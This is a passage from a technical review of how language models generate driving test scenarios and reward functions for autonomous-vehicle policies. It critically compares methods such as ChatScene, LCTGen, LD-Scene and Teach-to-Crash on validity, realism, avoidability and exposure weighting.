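A designer may omit a term for good reason. The Farama Foundation left following distance out of highway-env's reward, reasoning that a good policy will keep its distance anyway because the car in front could brake at any time. This follows Knox and colleagues' advice to reward results instead of methods. But it works only if the penalty for a crash is large enough, and the default reward makes it worthwhile to accept a 48 percent chance of a crash in order to drive at 30 metres per second instead of 20.

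People reviewing a reward also need measurements, because force and hard braking barely show on video. In one of the robot tasks, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Someone reviewing a driving reward would need to see the acceleration and the distance to other road users alongside the video.

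## How language models generate driving scenarios

A language model can turn an engineer's description of a test, such as "a cyclist emerges from behind a parked van", into a scenario that a simulator can run. The simulator needs details that the description leaves out, and the model can fill them in. These include the road, the van's position, a starting point where the van hides the cyclist, the cyclist's speed and the moment the cyclist sets off.

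Methods for generating driving scenarios differ mainly in what the language model writes. It can write a program for the simulator, a short list of numbers that a separate traffic model turns into movement, or a loss function (a formula that scores how the other road users move). Each method tends to leave out a different part of the request.

### A program in a scenario language

Many researchers have the model write in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios that works with CARLA. As Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scenic*, a program in this language defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the road users do in them. In simplified form, ignoring the exact syntax, a program for the cyclist might look like this:

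```
cyclist_speed    = between 2 and 6 metres per second
trigger_distance = between 5 and 20 metres

test car : in a lane, more than 50 metres from any intersection
van      : parked at the kerb, 30 metres ahead of the test car
cyclist  : just beyond the van, facing across the road
           rides out when the test car is within trigger_distance
```

Scenic draws new values for every run, so one program produces many versions of the same scenario. Most are harmless, because a collision requires the right timing. For example, a cyclist who is 4 metres from the car's path and rides at 4 metres per second reaches it in one second. In that time the car, at 36 km/h, travels 10 metres. If the cyclist sets off when the car is 20 metres away, he can cross before it arrives.

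Language models have had few Scenic programs to learn from. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) reports that asking a model directly for Scenic code often produced programs that did not compile or that called functions Scenic does not have. ScenicNL (2024) starts from police crash reports and returns compiler errors to the model so that it can correct its program. This repairs the syntax, but the programs still do not always match the reports, according to *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026).

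ChatScene assembles scenarios from a library of short code snippets rather than writing new code for each request. GPT-4 wrote the snippets in advance, and people corrected them by hand. For a new scenario, the model splits the description into the other road user's behaviour, the road layout and the starting position. A program then finds the stored snippet that best matches each part and joins the three into one script.

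One of Zhang and colleagues' snippets nearly fits the request. In its description, a cyclist sprints from behind a bus stop and stops in front of the car. The code sets the cyclist's speed, the distance at which he starts and the point where he stops, but it does not create a bus stop. The starting-position snippet has to hide the cyclist. If the search returns one that only places him ahead on the right, the script still runs and he still rides out, but he is visible from the car the whole time.

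*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has the model write new code one part at a time. The model starts with the map and weather, then adds the road layout, the test car, each of the other road users and the conditions for starting and ending the run. For each part, it receives the code so far, three similar snippets and passages from the Scenic documentation. Having the earlier code lets it place a cyclist, for example, relative to a van it has already added.

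They compared this with two older approaches on 123 descriptions, most of them based on US crash categories and United Nations vehicle regulations.

| How the program is written | Programs that compiled, out of 123 |
|---|---|
| Whole script at once, with retrieved examples | 20 |
| Stored snippets joined together | 37 |
| One part at a time (Chat2Scenic) | 94 |

Gao and colleagues built the benchmark and ran all three approaches themselves, so the size of the advantage needs an independent check. A program can also compile without matching the request. When Chat2Scenic's confidence about the weather or the map is low, it defaults to clear noon weather in one CARLA town. A request for fog could therefore produce a sunny scenario with no error message.

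Simpler requests work much better. In *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation*, Fu, Zha and colleagues (2025) gave o4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a few example scripts from ChatScene and asked for scripts that would produce three types of collision in CARLA. They counted a script as successful if it ran without errors and produced the right type of collision. Overall, 81 of 90 scripts succeeded, including 27 of the 30 for a collision between a car and a cyclist.

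These scripts control every road user, including the test car, so the 90 percent success rate measures how well the models can stage a crash. A trained driving policy might brake in the same situation, so the rate does not measure how often such a policy would crash.

For *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned summaries of collision reports into Scenic programs in about 30 seconds each. The programs typically needed only minor human corrections, but it is hard to tell how many would have worked without them.

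### Starting from a crash report

Crash reports describe real events but often leave out exact speeds and positions. Safa and colleagues handle this by putting a structured form between the report and the program. GPT-4o mini reads the written summary, the police sketch and the relevant traffic rules, then fills in the weather, road type, vehicles and rules that were broken. In response to a second prompt, it checks every entry against the report. Ordinary software then inserts the entries into a prepared Scenic template and gives uncertain quantities a range. For example, a speed of 10 metres per second becomes a range of 8 to 12.

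The language model never writes Scenic code in this design, which removes most opportunities for syntax errors. But the form and the template limit what a scenario can contain, so the request could produce a valid script for a different accident. The published form lists only cars and trucks as vehicle types. The model may add a new type when nothing fits, but the software picks a random car model for anything other than a truck, so the cyclist could end up as a car. The template for straight roads covers only head-on and car-following situations, and neither matches someone emerging from the kerb. If the direction of travel is missing, the software assumes that the other vehicle is oncoming, because that carries the highest risk.

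The model filled in the form accurately for the types of crashes the form was designed to describe. Safa and colleagues sampled 100 cases from a US government database of 2,538 and compared 50 of the completed forms with forms written by people. The model's entries for weather and road layout were all correct, and its entries for vehicles and broken rules were 97 to 98 percent correct.

Safa and colleagues then generated 2,000 variations per scenario in CARLA, with the open-source driving software Autoware controlling the test car. Two people rated 20 sample scenes, and for the two best-reproduced scenarios, more than 80 percent of the ratings described the scene as a full match with the original crash. Safa and colleagues state that the scenarios consistently triggered the intended traffic violations, but they do not report what percentage of scripts ran or what percentage of drives ended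 in a collision. Their violation counts for six scenarios also do not separate Autoware's violations from those scripted for the other vehicle.

*CrashAgent* (2025) presents a system that can reconstruct a crash and then change it. The system rebuilt a crash in which a car hit a deer, then created a version with more vehicles. It can also identify who was responsible and generate a version in which the test car behaves differently and avoids the collision.

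### Numbers for a traffic model to fill in

Scripted road users follow simple commands, such as "keep to the lane until the car is 10 metres away". *Language Conditioned Traffic Generation* (Tan, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a neural network trained on recorded traffic to make movement more natural. The paper's system, LCTGen, uses GPT-4 only to translate the description into six numbers for the road and eight for each vehicle. A program finds a similar stretch of road in a library of real maps. The network then places the vehicles on it and produces five seconds of motion.

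For the cyclist request, the code for the two road users might mean the following:

| Entry | Van | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Position relative to the test car | Front right | Front right |
| Distance from the test car | 20–40 m | 20–40 m |
| Direction | Same as the test car | Across the road |
| Speed | 0–2.5 m/s | 2.5–5 m/s |
| Next actions | Keep speed | Keep speed |

The code has no entry for the type of road user, and the system generates only vehicles, so the cyclist becomes a slow vehicle. The code also describes every vehicle relative to the test car and does not record that the van hides the cyclist. It gives both the same position and distance, so the network may place the cyclist in front of the van. The output will still be a complete traffic scene, because the network always fills in missing details.

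Tan and colleagues trained the network on 68,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested how closely it reconstructed 2,500 others. The average position error was 1.3, compared with 6.7 for the better of two earlier methods. Without the code, LCTGen's error was 6.3, so nearly all the improvement came from the code.

In this test, however, fixed rules calculated the code from the recording that the network had to reconstruct. The result therefore shows that the network can turn a correct code into realistic motion, but it does not test how well GPT-4 interprets a description. On average, 6.7 percent of the vehicles in a scene collided, although nobody had asked for a collision.

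*Language-Driven Interactive Traffic Trajectory Generation* (2024), which presents a competing method, reports that LCTGen sometimes generates a right turn when the description asks for a left turn. It also criticizes LCTGen for ignoring interactions between vehicles. This criticism seems too strong, because LCTGen's network exchanges information between vehicles. However, the code gives the user no way to specify an interaction.

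### A loss function for the other drivers

The language model can also write an objective for the other road users, much as it writes a reward for the test car. In CTG++ (2023) and LD-Scene (Mingxing Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), this objective is a loss function, which scores each set of trajectories, with lower scores for closer matches to the request. Both systems generate the trajectories with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until realistic trajectories remain. At every step, the program adjusts the trajectories slightly to lower the loss.

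LD-Scene also handles only vehicles, so the request would have to change to "a car pulls out from behind a parked van". A simple loss for making this car, the attacker, hit the test car is the squared distance between them at a given moment:

L = (x_a − x_t)² + (y_a − y_t)².

Here (x_a, y_a) is the position of the attacker and (x_t, y_t) that of the test car. The gradient shows how L changes when the attacker moves:

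∇L = (2(x_a − x_t), 2(y_a − y_t)).

Suppose the test car will be at (30, 0) in three seconds and the diffusion model has put the attacker at (34, 6), with all distances in metres. The gradient is (8, 12). One step against the gradient, with a step size of 0.05, moves the attacker by (−0.4, −0.6) to (33.6, 5.4) and shrinks the gap from 7.2 to 6.5 metres. After 20 such steps, the gap would be 0.9 metres, so the two cars would collide.

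The diffusion model partly counteracts this movement, because each of its own steps pulls the trajectory back towards ordinary driving. LD-Scene also applies the gradient to a compressed description of the traffic, which another network decodes into accelerations and turning rates, so the attacker cannot jump sideways to reach its target.

The squared distance alone would also reward driving through the parked van. Peng and colleagues therefore add penalties for hitting other vehicles and for leaving the road. The off-road penalty is

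1 − d/p if d is at most p, and 0 otherwise,

where d is the distance from the centre of the vehicle to the nearest point outside the road and p is the smallest acceptable distance. With p at 2 metres, a car whose centre is half a metre from the edge gets a penalty of 0.75. This keeps cars off the pavement, but it would also discourage a scenario in which someone rides off the pavement into the road.

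GPT-4o writes the attack term and chooses the weights. It classifies the request as weak, medium or strong, then picks weights from 0 to 1, 1 to 10, or 10 to 100 respectively. If the code fails a test run, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again. As with reward code, a reversed sign could still pass the test run, and the attacker would then move away instead of attacking.

The experiments used nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. LD-Scene took two seconds of recorded traffic and generated the next six seconds, while a rule-based planner drove the test car. The vehicle that started closest to the test car became the attacker. The two comparison methods, AdvSim and Strive, also alter traffic to cause a collision, but with objectives written by people. The table gives the percentage of each outcome.

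| Method | Attacker hits test car | Attacker hits another vehicle | Attacker leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 24.7 | 0.6 | 15.6 |
| Strive | 22.7 | 0.9 | 18.9 |
| LD-Scene, no loss function | 1.3 | 6.1 | 11.4 |
| LD-Scene, full loss function | 40.8 | 4.9 | 12.5 |

The loss function works, since the rate of collisions with the test car rose from 1.3 to 40.8 percent. The comparison with AdvSim and Strive doesn't isolate the language model's contribution, because those methods also differ in how they generate traffic. LD-Scene also produces ten versions of each scene and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

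Peng and colleagues describe the unintended collisions as within reasonable ranges, but the attacker hit other vehicles five to nine times as often as in the older methods. The rate was even higher without the loss function, so the loss function is not the cause. The cause seems to be the underlying diffusion model. Peng and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o's code failed.

The collision rate rose from 30.6 percent for the weak attack request to 40.8 percent for the medium one, then fell slightly to 39.3 percent for the strong one, which asked the attacker to overtake and hit the test car at high speed. The share of attackers that left the road rose from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. This is consistent with a general concern in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) that stronger constraints push generated traffic further from real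 data.

### Changing the weather with a prompt

Companies also build tools that take instructions in ordinary language, such as Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer1, which changes how a recorded or simulated drive looks. Fu and colleagues gave it outlines and depth maps from crashes they had simulated in CARLA, with prompts such as "rainy night", and it produced realistic video of the same events. They say it was trained on about 20 million hours of video, a figure outsiders cannot easily check.

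Their own measurements cover only 15 videos. Motion was smoother in the Cosmos videos than in those from two other video generators, with an average acceleration in the image of 1.0 compared with 3.4 and 5.6. But Cosmos had an advantage because its videos followed movements CARLA had already calculated. None of the measurements tests whether a small object, such as a half-hidden cyclist, is still recognizable after the change.

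The prompt also changes only how the video looks, so if the original simulation had a dry road, a car in the snowy version brakes as if the road were still dry. Such videos could help test whether a camera system recognizes a cyclist in snow, but not whether the car can stop in time.

### Searching for the collision

Simulating a correctly described dangerous situation rarely produces a collision on the first try, so several systems also search over the scenario's details. In *LeGEND* (2024), one language model turns an accident report into an ordered list of what each vehicle did, and another converts the list into a formal scenario with adjustable values. A conventional search algorithm then looks for values that make the situation critical.

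After every ten simulations, ChatScene takes the settings that led to collisions, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and draws the next values from the range μ − σ to μ + σ. For example, if the car was on average 10 metres from the cyclist when the cyclist set off in those collisions, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the next simulations use distances between 8 and 12 metres. This quickly produces more collisions of the same type, but the search may stop testing other dangerous distances, such as those around 18 metres.

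Zhang and colleagues tested the system on eight types of situation in CARLA, with five descriptions of each and ten routes. They ran 50 simulations for every combination, or 20,000 in total, and kept the two worst collisions from each set of 50. They then used the resulting 800 scenes to test policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The policies crashed in 83.1 percent of drives, compared with 58.4 to 67.6 percent in scenes generated by four earlier methods.

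ChatScene's 83.1 percent collision rate covers only the 4 percent of simulations that its search kept, so it does not describe a typical script. The earlier methods also kept only their most dangerous scenes, but they started from one scenario per situation, while ChatScene started from five. ChatScene's advantage therefore comes from both the quality of its descriptions and a broader search.

The policies were also easy to defeat. Their only inputs were the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its turning rate and a signal for vehicles ahead, so they could not detect a cyclist waiting at the roadside, even one in plain view. A policy with cameras might have crashed much less often.

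### Retraining on the generated scenarios

Zhang and colleagues also used the scenes to improve a policy. They took the policy they had used to select the worst collisions and trained a separate copy for each of the eight situations, using scenes from eight of the ten routes. The test scenes came from the other two routes and from all five generation methods, so only about a fifth were ChatScene's. The table gives the average collision rate over the eight situations.

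| Scenes used for retraining | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 55.9% |
| Earlier methods | 13.5–21.6% |
| ChatScene | 4.3% |

Retraining on any of the scenes helped a lot, and ChatScene's helped most. Policies retrained on its scenes also had the highest overall score, 0.905, compared with 0.632 before retraining and at most 0.864 for the other methods. This score combines collisions with nine other measures, such as route completion and smooth driving.

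As training went on, however, the policy learned to stop. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested saved versions of each policy at intervals and reported the one with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30 percent of the route. They chose this limit because the staged danger usually comes after that point. But a car that stops at 35 percent would also qualify, and it might never reach the cyclist.

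The high overall score suggests that the reported policies did more than stop, but the retraining results do not list route completion separately. The test also used only dangerous scenes, where stopping is often the right response. Testing the policy on the same routes without a staged danger would show whether it had learned to avoid the cyclist or had become reluctant to drive.

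## Whether generated scenarios are valid tests

Most papers on generated scenarios report a success rate, but they define success in very different ways. Gao, Miao and colleagues counted programs that compiled, Fu and colleagues counted scripts that staged the right type of crash, and Zhang and colleagues counted drives that ended in a collision. To know whether a scenario is a fair test of a driving policy, one needs answers to five questions:

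1. Does it run? Researchers count the scripts that the simulator executes without an error.
2. Does it match the request? People compare the simulated scene with the description or the crash report.
3. Is it physically and behaviourally plausible? Software can check speeds and positions against fixed limits, but judging behaviour takes recorded traffic or human raters.
4. Could a competent driver have avoided the crash? This requires a model of such a driver, or at least a rule about space and time.
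5. How often does it occur on real roads? Only records of ordinary driving can answer this.

The share of generated scenarios that count as valid tests can vary widely with the criterion. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, write highway scenarios for CARLA in which two cars try to hit the test car. With the test car set to drive at 60 mph, 4,493 of the 4,500 requested scenarios ran and 4,093 ended in a collision, a success rate of 91 percent. By the researchers' own rule, only about 1,650 of the collisions were avoidable. They do not estimate how often any of these situations would arise on a road.

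Researchers most often answer the first two questions. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of older methods, reports that most studies ignored whether the failure was avoidable.

### Running and matching the request

Nearly all of Ghazal and colleagues' scenarios ran because the format allows few mistakes. Each of the two attacking cars gets six pairs of numbers, and each pair gives a speed and one of eight positions around the test car. A program trims out-of-range speeds and discards malformed scenarios, but it does not check that the attackers occupy different positions. The only collision sensor is on the test car, so a crash between the attackers would not be recorded.

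A scenario can also run without testing anything relevant. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which presents a system that turns one known failure into many variants, describes checks for this. Every road user must start on the road and must not overlap the test car, and the route must still pass the place that matters for the original failure. If the failure involved a red light, for example, the new route needs a traffic light.

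Checking that a scenario matches the request still depends largely on people, often the system's own developers. *Txt2Sce* (2025) relied on its three authors to compare the scenarios with the accident reports. Safa and colleagues had two people count the traffic violations in six reconstructed crashes. The software's count matched both people's counts in four crashes and one person's count in the other two.

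Users seem less satisfied than these checks suggest. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports that 76.19 percent of survey responses called scenarios from language models inaccurate. The sample may be small, since 16 of 21 responses would give that percentage. The paper's examples of faults include cars that go from 0 to 100 mph instantly and a car that stops at an intersection while still described as moving.

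The first of these faults is easy to detect. Even if the car took half a second to reach 100 mph, it would need an acceleration of about 89 m/s², roughly nine times what ordinary tyres allow. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a physical check like this among its five layers of evaluation, though its example is a neural network trained on highway manoeuvres, not a language model.

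Behaviour is harder to check. A car that drives alongside the test car for a minute and then swerves into it breaks no law of physics, but few real drivers would do this. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) warns of scenarios that are "syntactically valid but semantically implausible".

### Language models as judges of realism

In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could judge the realism of driving scenarios. They took 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, a public dataset of simulated drives, each with the test car and one other vehicle. They made eight variants of each scenario by raising or lowering the other vehicle's position, rotation, velocity or angular velocity by 1 percent, one property at a time. A program described all 576 scenarios in words and numbers, and each model judged every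 scenario ten times. In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a program called DriveRLR and repeated the experiment with newer models.

The 1 percent change applies to map coordinates, so it moves a vehicle farther when the vehicle starts farther from the map's origin. In the printed example, the other vehicle starts at −273.2 on one axis, and a 1 percent change moves it 2.7 metres, most of the width of a lane. The same change would hardly move a vehicle near the origin. Wu and colleagues replayed all 512 variants and concluded that they were still realistic.

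Robustness here means that a model calls both the original and its variant realistic, and does so consistently. If it calls the original realistic in a of ten runs and the variant in b of ten, the score is

(a + b)/2 + min(a, b) − |a − b|,

which simplifies to a + b − 1.5·|a − b|. Ten out of ten for both gives the maximum of 20. Ten for one and none for the other gives the minimum of −5, and none for either gives 0.

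The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other two. It shows how far a and b differed on average, assuming the models accepted originals and variants about equally often.

| Model | Judged realistic | Robustness score | Difference between a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 12.59 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.7% | 9.48 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 5.60 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 10.74 | 1.0 |
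| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 12.37 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 12.90 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 has the lowest score of the three newer models, mainly because it called fewer scenarios realistic. Wu and colleagues describe it as the weakest, but its verdicts seem to have changed very little between an original scenario and its variant. Its score varied a lot by road, from 16.87 on one to 7.16 on another.

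It is unclear whether GPT-5 was wrong to reject those scenarios. DeepScenario's claim to realism is based on constraints in the software that generated it, such as a safe distance between a new vehicle and the others, and on the use of real weather data. GPT-5 may have rejected the scenarios for something unrealistic that these constraints allow. The experiment also contains no unrealistic scenarios, so a program that always printed "realistic" would score 20 and beat every model in the table. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would accept an impossible scenario, which is the more dangerous mistake in a filter for test scenarios.

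Wu and colleagues suggest using the robustness score to guide scenario generation. A search that maximizes this score would favour any scenario the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

There seems to be no published comparison of language models' realism judgments with human ratings or recorded traffic. The closest evidence comes from easier tasks. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 judged whether answers about driving videos matched a written annotation. On a sample of 100 answers, its agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotation gave DeepSeek-V3 the correct answer, which a model judging realism would not have.

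*An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) gives somewhat more direct evidence. Three researchers scored answers to "what if" questions about traffic for physical plausibility and other qualities, without seeing the scores from the model GLM-4.7. The paper concludes that GLM-4.7 reliably approximates expert judgement, but the researchers rated written answers, not simulated traffic.

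A language model used as a judge may also favour models from its own family. In *Robusto-2* (2026), Qwen3-4B rated how well answers from people and from other models agreed, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average agreement between people and models was 0.218, but it fell to −0.004 without the models from the Qwen family. A judge may similarly rate a scenario's realism too highly if a model from its own family wrote the scenario.

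### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

If a car drops out of the sky in front of the test car, researchers learn nothing about the driving policy from the resulting crash. Searches designed to cause collisions often produce less extreme versions of this problem, so researchers need a way to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

Ghazal and colleagues look at the last two seconds before impact. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in that time, the test car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

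d = v²/(2a) + 1.5,

where v is its speed and a is a braking rate of 6.5 m/s². At 60 mph, d is 57 metres, and at 48 mph it is 37 metres. The table compares Teach-to-Crash with ChatScene and with PAFOT, a search method that uses no language model.

| Method | Scenarios with a collision, 60 mph | Avoidable share of collisions, 60 mph | Avoidable share of collisions, 48 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 52.4% | 23.6% | 78.7% |
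| PAFOT | 77.7% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 91.1% | 39.8% | 80.3% |

Slowing the test car by 20 percent doubled the avoidable share for Teach-to-Crash and more than tripled it for ChatScene. PAFOT's share stayed the same, so the shorter stopping distance can't fully explain the results. When Ghazal and colleagues replaced CARLA's built-in driver with a learned one at the higher speed setting, the share for Teach-to-Crash rose to 84.1 percent. Avoidability evidently depends on the car as well as the scenario, so researchers would have to recalculate it for each policy they test.

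The rule is also lenient, because it doesn't account for reaction time. In the cyclist scenario from the discussion of Scenic, suppose the cyclist sets off when the car is 10 metres away and travelling at 36 km/h. If the car brakes immediately at 6.5 m/s², it stops in 7.7 metres. If it takes half a second to react, it covers 5 metres before braking and reaches the cyclist's path at about 21 km/h.

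The rule could count a collision with a cyclist as avoidable even if the cyclist appeared too late for the car to brake. It requires only one moment when the road ahead was clear, and the road may have been clear two seconds before the impact. It could also count a collision as avoidable when another vehicle rams the car from the side on an otherwise empty road. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a simplification and gives only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

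*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a crash as avoidable if both the camera and the lidar, a laser scanner, detected the other road user in at least 90 percent of the frames from the last three seconds. This excludes crashes with a cyclist who appears at the last moment. But if "detected" depends on the car's own recognition software, it also excludes failures that a test should find, namely crashes in which the software overlooked a visible cyclist.

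Some methods filter scenes before they try to cause a crash. The filter in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), which introduced Strive, removes only the most obvious cases, where the test car would be a "sitting duck" because it never moves faster than 1 metre per second.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes a more demanding standard, which compares the automated car with a skilled and attentive human driver across a whole class of scenarios. For example, if the simulated human crashes in 2 percent of cut-ins and the car in 1 percent, the car does better, though it may still crash in a few cases that the human would have handled. According to the paper, the result depends strongly on the choice of driver model.

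### Why a crash rate on scenarios is not a crash rate on roads

Even a plausible and avoidable crash may be extremely rare. To estimate how often a policy would crash on the road, each class of scenario needs a weight for its exposure, meaning how often a car encounters it:

crashes per kilometre = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …

Here λ is the number of encounters per kilometre with one class of scenario, and p is the probability that the policy crashes in such an encounter.

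Suppose a model generates 100 scenarios in each of three classes, and two policies drive all 300. The exposures and crash rates are invented.

| Scenario class | Encounters per million km | Policy A crashes | Policy B crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 200 | 1% | 8% |
| Cyclist emerges from behind a van | 10 | 29% | 10% |
| Car approaches on the wrong side | 1 | 60% | 12% |
| All 300 scenarios | – | 30% | 10% |

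Policy A fails three times as many tests as Policy B, but it would crash about a third as often on the road because it does better in the situation that cars meet most. Across these situations, Policy A would have 200 · 0.01 + 10 · 0.29 + 1 · 0.60 = 5.5 crashes per million kilometres, and Policy B would have 16 + 1 + 0.12, or about 17.

A policy that crashes less often can still cause more harm. If only the wrong-way crashes were fatal, policy B would be safer, with 0.12 fatal crashes per million kilometres compared with 0.6. A full comparison would therefore also weight each class by severity.

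Exposure also matters within a class. Suppose the timing is dangerous in 1 percent of real encounters with emerging cyclists but in 50 percent of generated ones, and that a policy crashes in 40 percent of the dangerous cases and none of the others. Its crash rate is 20 percent in the generated encounters and 0.4 percent in the real ones. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting each dangerous case by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, but only if they know both percentages. A search that keeps only the worst collisions, as ChatScene's does, makes the percentage for generated encounters hard to work out.

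Reliable exposure figures are hard to get. Crash databases record encounters that ended in crashes but omit those that drivers handled safely. Recorded traffic includes both, but the 1,000 drives in nuScenes total less than six hours. A situation that occurs once every thousand hours would almost certainly not appear in them.

### What a claim of coverage would need

To claim that their scenarios cover the situations a car will meet, developers need a list of scenario classes with a range for every variable, evidence that the tests sampled those ranges, and an estimate of how often real traffic falls outside the list. They could make this estimate by taking a random sample of recorded encounters and trying to assign each to a class. If all the encounters in a sample of 300 fit, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of encounters fall outside the list.

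A count of distinct scenarios doesn't show how much they differ. Ghazal and colleagues report that Teach-to-Crash found 405 distinct collision patterns per run at the higher speed, compared with 236 for PAFOT and 199 for ChatScene. They reduce each scenario to 12 entries, each giving one attacker's position and speed range at one of six steps, and count two patterns as distinct if any entry differs. The 405 patterns are a tiny fraction of the about 10²¹ possible combinations. They also report an average diversity score of 0.547 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two scenarios at that distance share seven or eight of their 12 entries.

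All of these scenarios also take place on one map, on a sunny day, with two attacking cars and no pedestrians, so generating more of them would not test driving near cyclists or in rain.

### When one model writes both the reward and the tests

A model that omits a hazard when it writes the reward may omit it again when it writes the scenarios. For example, if it leaves out the possibility that someone opens the door of a parked car, the reward has no term for the distance to parked cars, and no door opens in training or testing. The policy can then drive past parked cars with 30 centimetres to spare and get the maximum score. Even a heavy collision penalty would not discourage this, because the policy never hits an open door.

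When a language model writes both the reward and the test scenarios, it can leave the same hazard out of both, so that the hazard is neither penalized nor tested. How often this happens depends on whether the omissions occur together. Suppose the model omits any given hazard from the reward with probability 0.1 and from the scenarios with probability 0.1. If the omissions are independent, it omits the hazard from both with probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, or an average of 0.5 hazards in a list of 50. If they always coincide, the probability is 0.1, or an average of 5 hazards. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.055, or an average of nearly 3 hazards.

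No study seems to have measured this correlation in driving. The nearest example is LearningFlow, in which GPT-4o writes the reward and chooses the training traffic. But Peng and colleagues had it choose from traffic densities and driving styles they had defined in advance, so any hazard missing from the traffic was their omission. The same correlation can occur when one engineer writes both the reward and the scenarios.

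Research on ordinary software provides indirect evidence. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the model had seen the faulty code detected 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written from the task description alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not seem to help. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to detect.

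The experiment measures the effect of seeing the code, which is only part of the problem. It suggests that a model should write driving scenarios without seeing the reward code. The earlier paper *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) also found that tests written from incorrect code tended to pass that code, but models seemed less misled by their own code than by code from elsewhere.

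Using a second model to write the scenarios might help catch hazards missing from the reward, though the evidence is mixed. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) reports that every model it tested made all seven types of coding error in its classification. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), which analyses 86,726 errors from seven models, reports that error patterns differ substantially between models. Neither result is about missing hazards. To study these directly, researchers could take a list of hazards from crash records, have a model write many rewards and scenario sets, and count how often the same hazard is missing from both.

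### Do generated tests find anything new?

Defenders of generated scenarios can reply that a test can be useful without representing ordinary traffic. If a policy hits a clearly visible cyclist whom it had time to avoid, engineers have found a fault, however rare the situation is. They can start fixing the fault without exposure figures, though they need those figures to decide how urgent it is or to claim that the car is safe. Waiting for such faults to appear on the road is hardly practical. Safa and colleagues cite an estimate that a car would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show statistically that it is as safe as a human driver.

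A fixed test suite contains only situations that somebody has already thought of, and developers can tune a policy until it passes. Generated variations can include situations that nobody has thought of. Safa and colleagues report that theirs exposed failures in Autoware that human reviewers had not expected, including traffic violations caused by faults in vehicle control, but they do not say how many failures there were.

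Teach-to-Crash found more collision patterns than other generators, which also supports the reply, but only indirectly, because Ghazal and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed suite. They did not check whether the methods found the same failures either. A direct comparison would run one policy on a fixed suite and a generated one, with the same amount of simulation for each, and count the avoidable failures that occurred in only one of them.

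The benefit may also come from searching, regardless of what writes the scenarios. PAFOT, which uses no language model, found more collisions per simulated hour than Teach-to-Crash at both speeds. It found 162 compared with 128 at 60 mph, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 197 compared with 145 at 48 mph, a difference that was significant.

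## Whether LLM-written rewards generalise safely

A policy that passes its tests in familiar traffic may fail on roads or among drivers absent from its training. Researchers test for this in two ways. In policy transfer, they run the trained policy unchanged in a new place. In reward reuse, they keep only the reward function and use it to train a new policy in the new place.

A car on the road depends on policy transfer, because it does not retrain when it turns into an unfamiliar street. Reward reuse matters to engineers who want to avoid searching for a new reward in every city. Good results from reward reuse are weak evidence of policy transfer, because the new policy has been trained extensively in the new place.

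### The same highway with new random seeds

The smallest change is to keep the road and place the other vehicles differently. Han and colleagues did this in three versions of the highway-env task: three lanes with a traffic density of 1, three lanes with 1.5, and four lanes with 2. They tested 100 random seeds in each version. Averaged over all three, they report a 22 percent higher success rate for the LLM-written reward, where success means 40 decisions without a collision.

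The wording leaves open whether the gain is 22 percent or 22 percentage points. If the hand-written reward had reached 70 percent, for example, the LLM-written one would have reached about 85 percent on the first reading and 92 percent on the second. The share of drives with a crash would then be about 15 percent on the first reading, nearly twice the 8 percent on the second.

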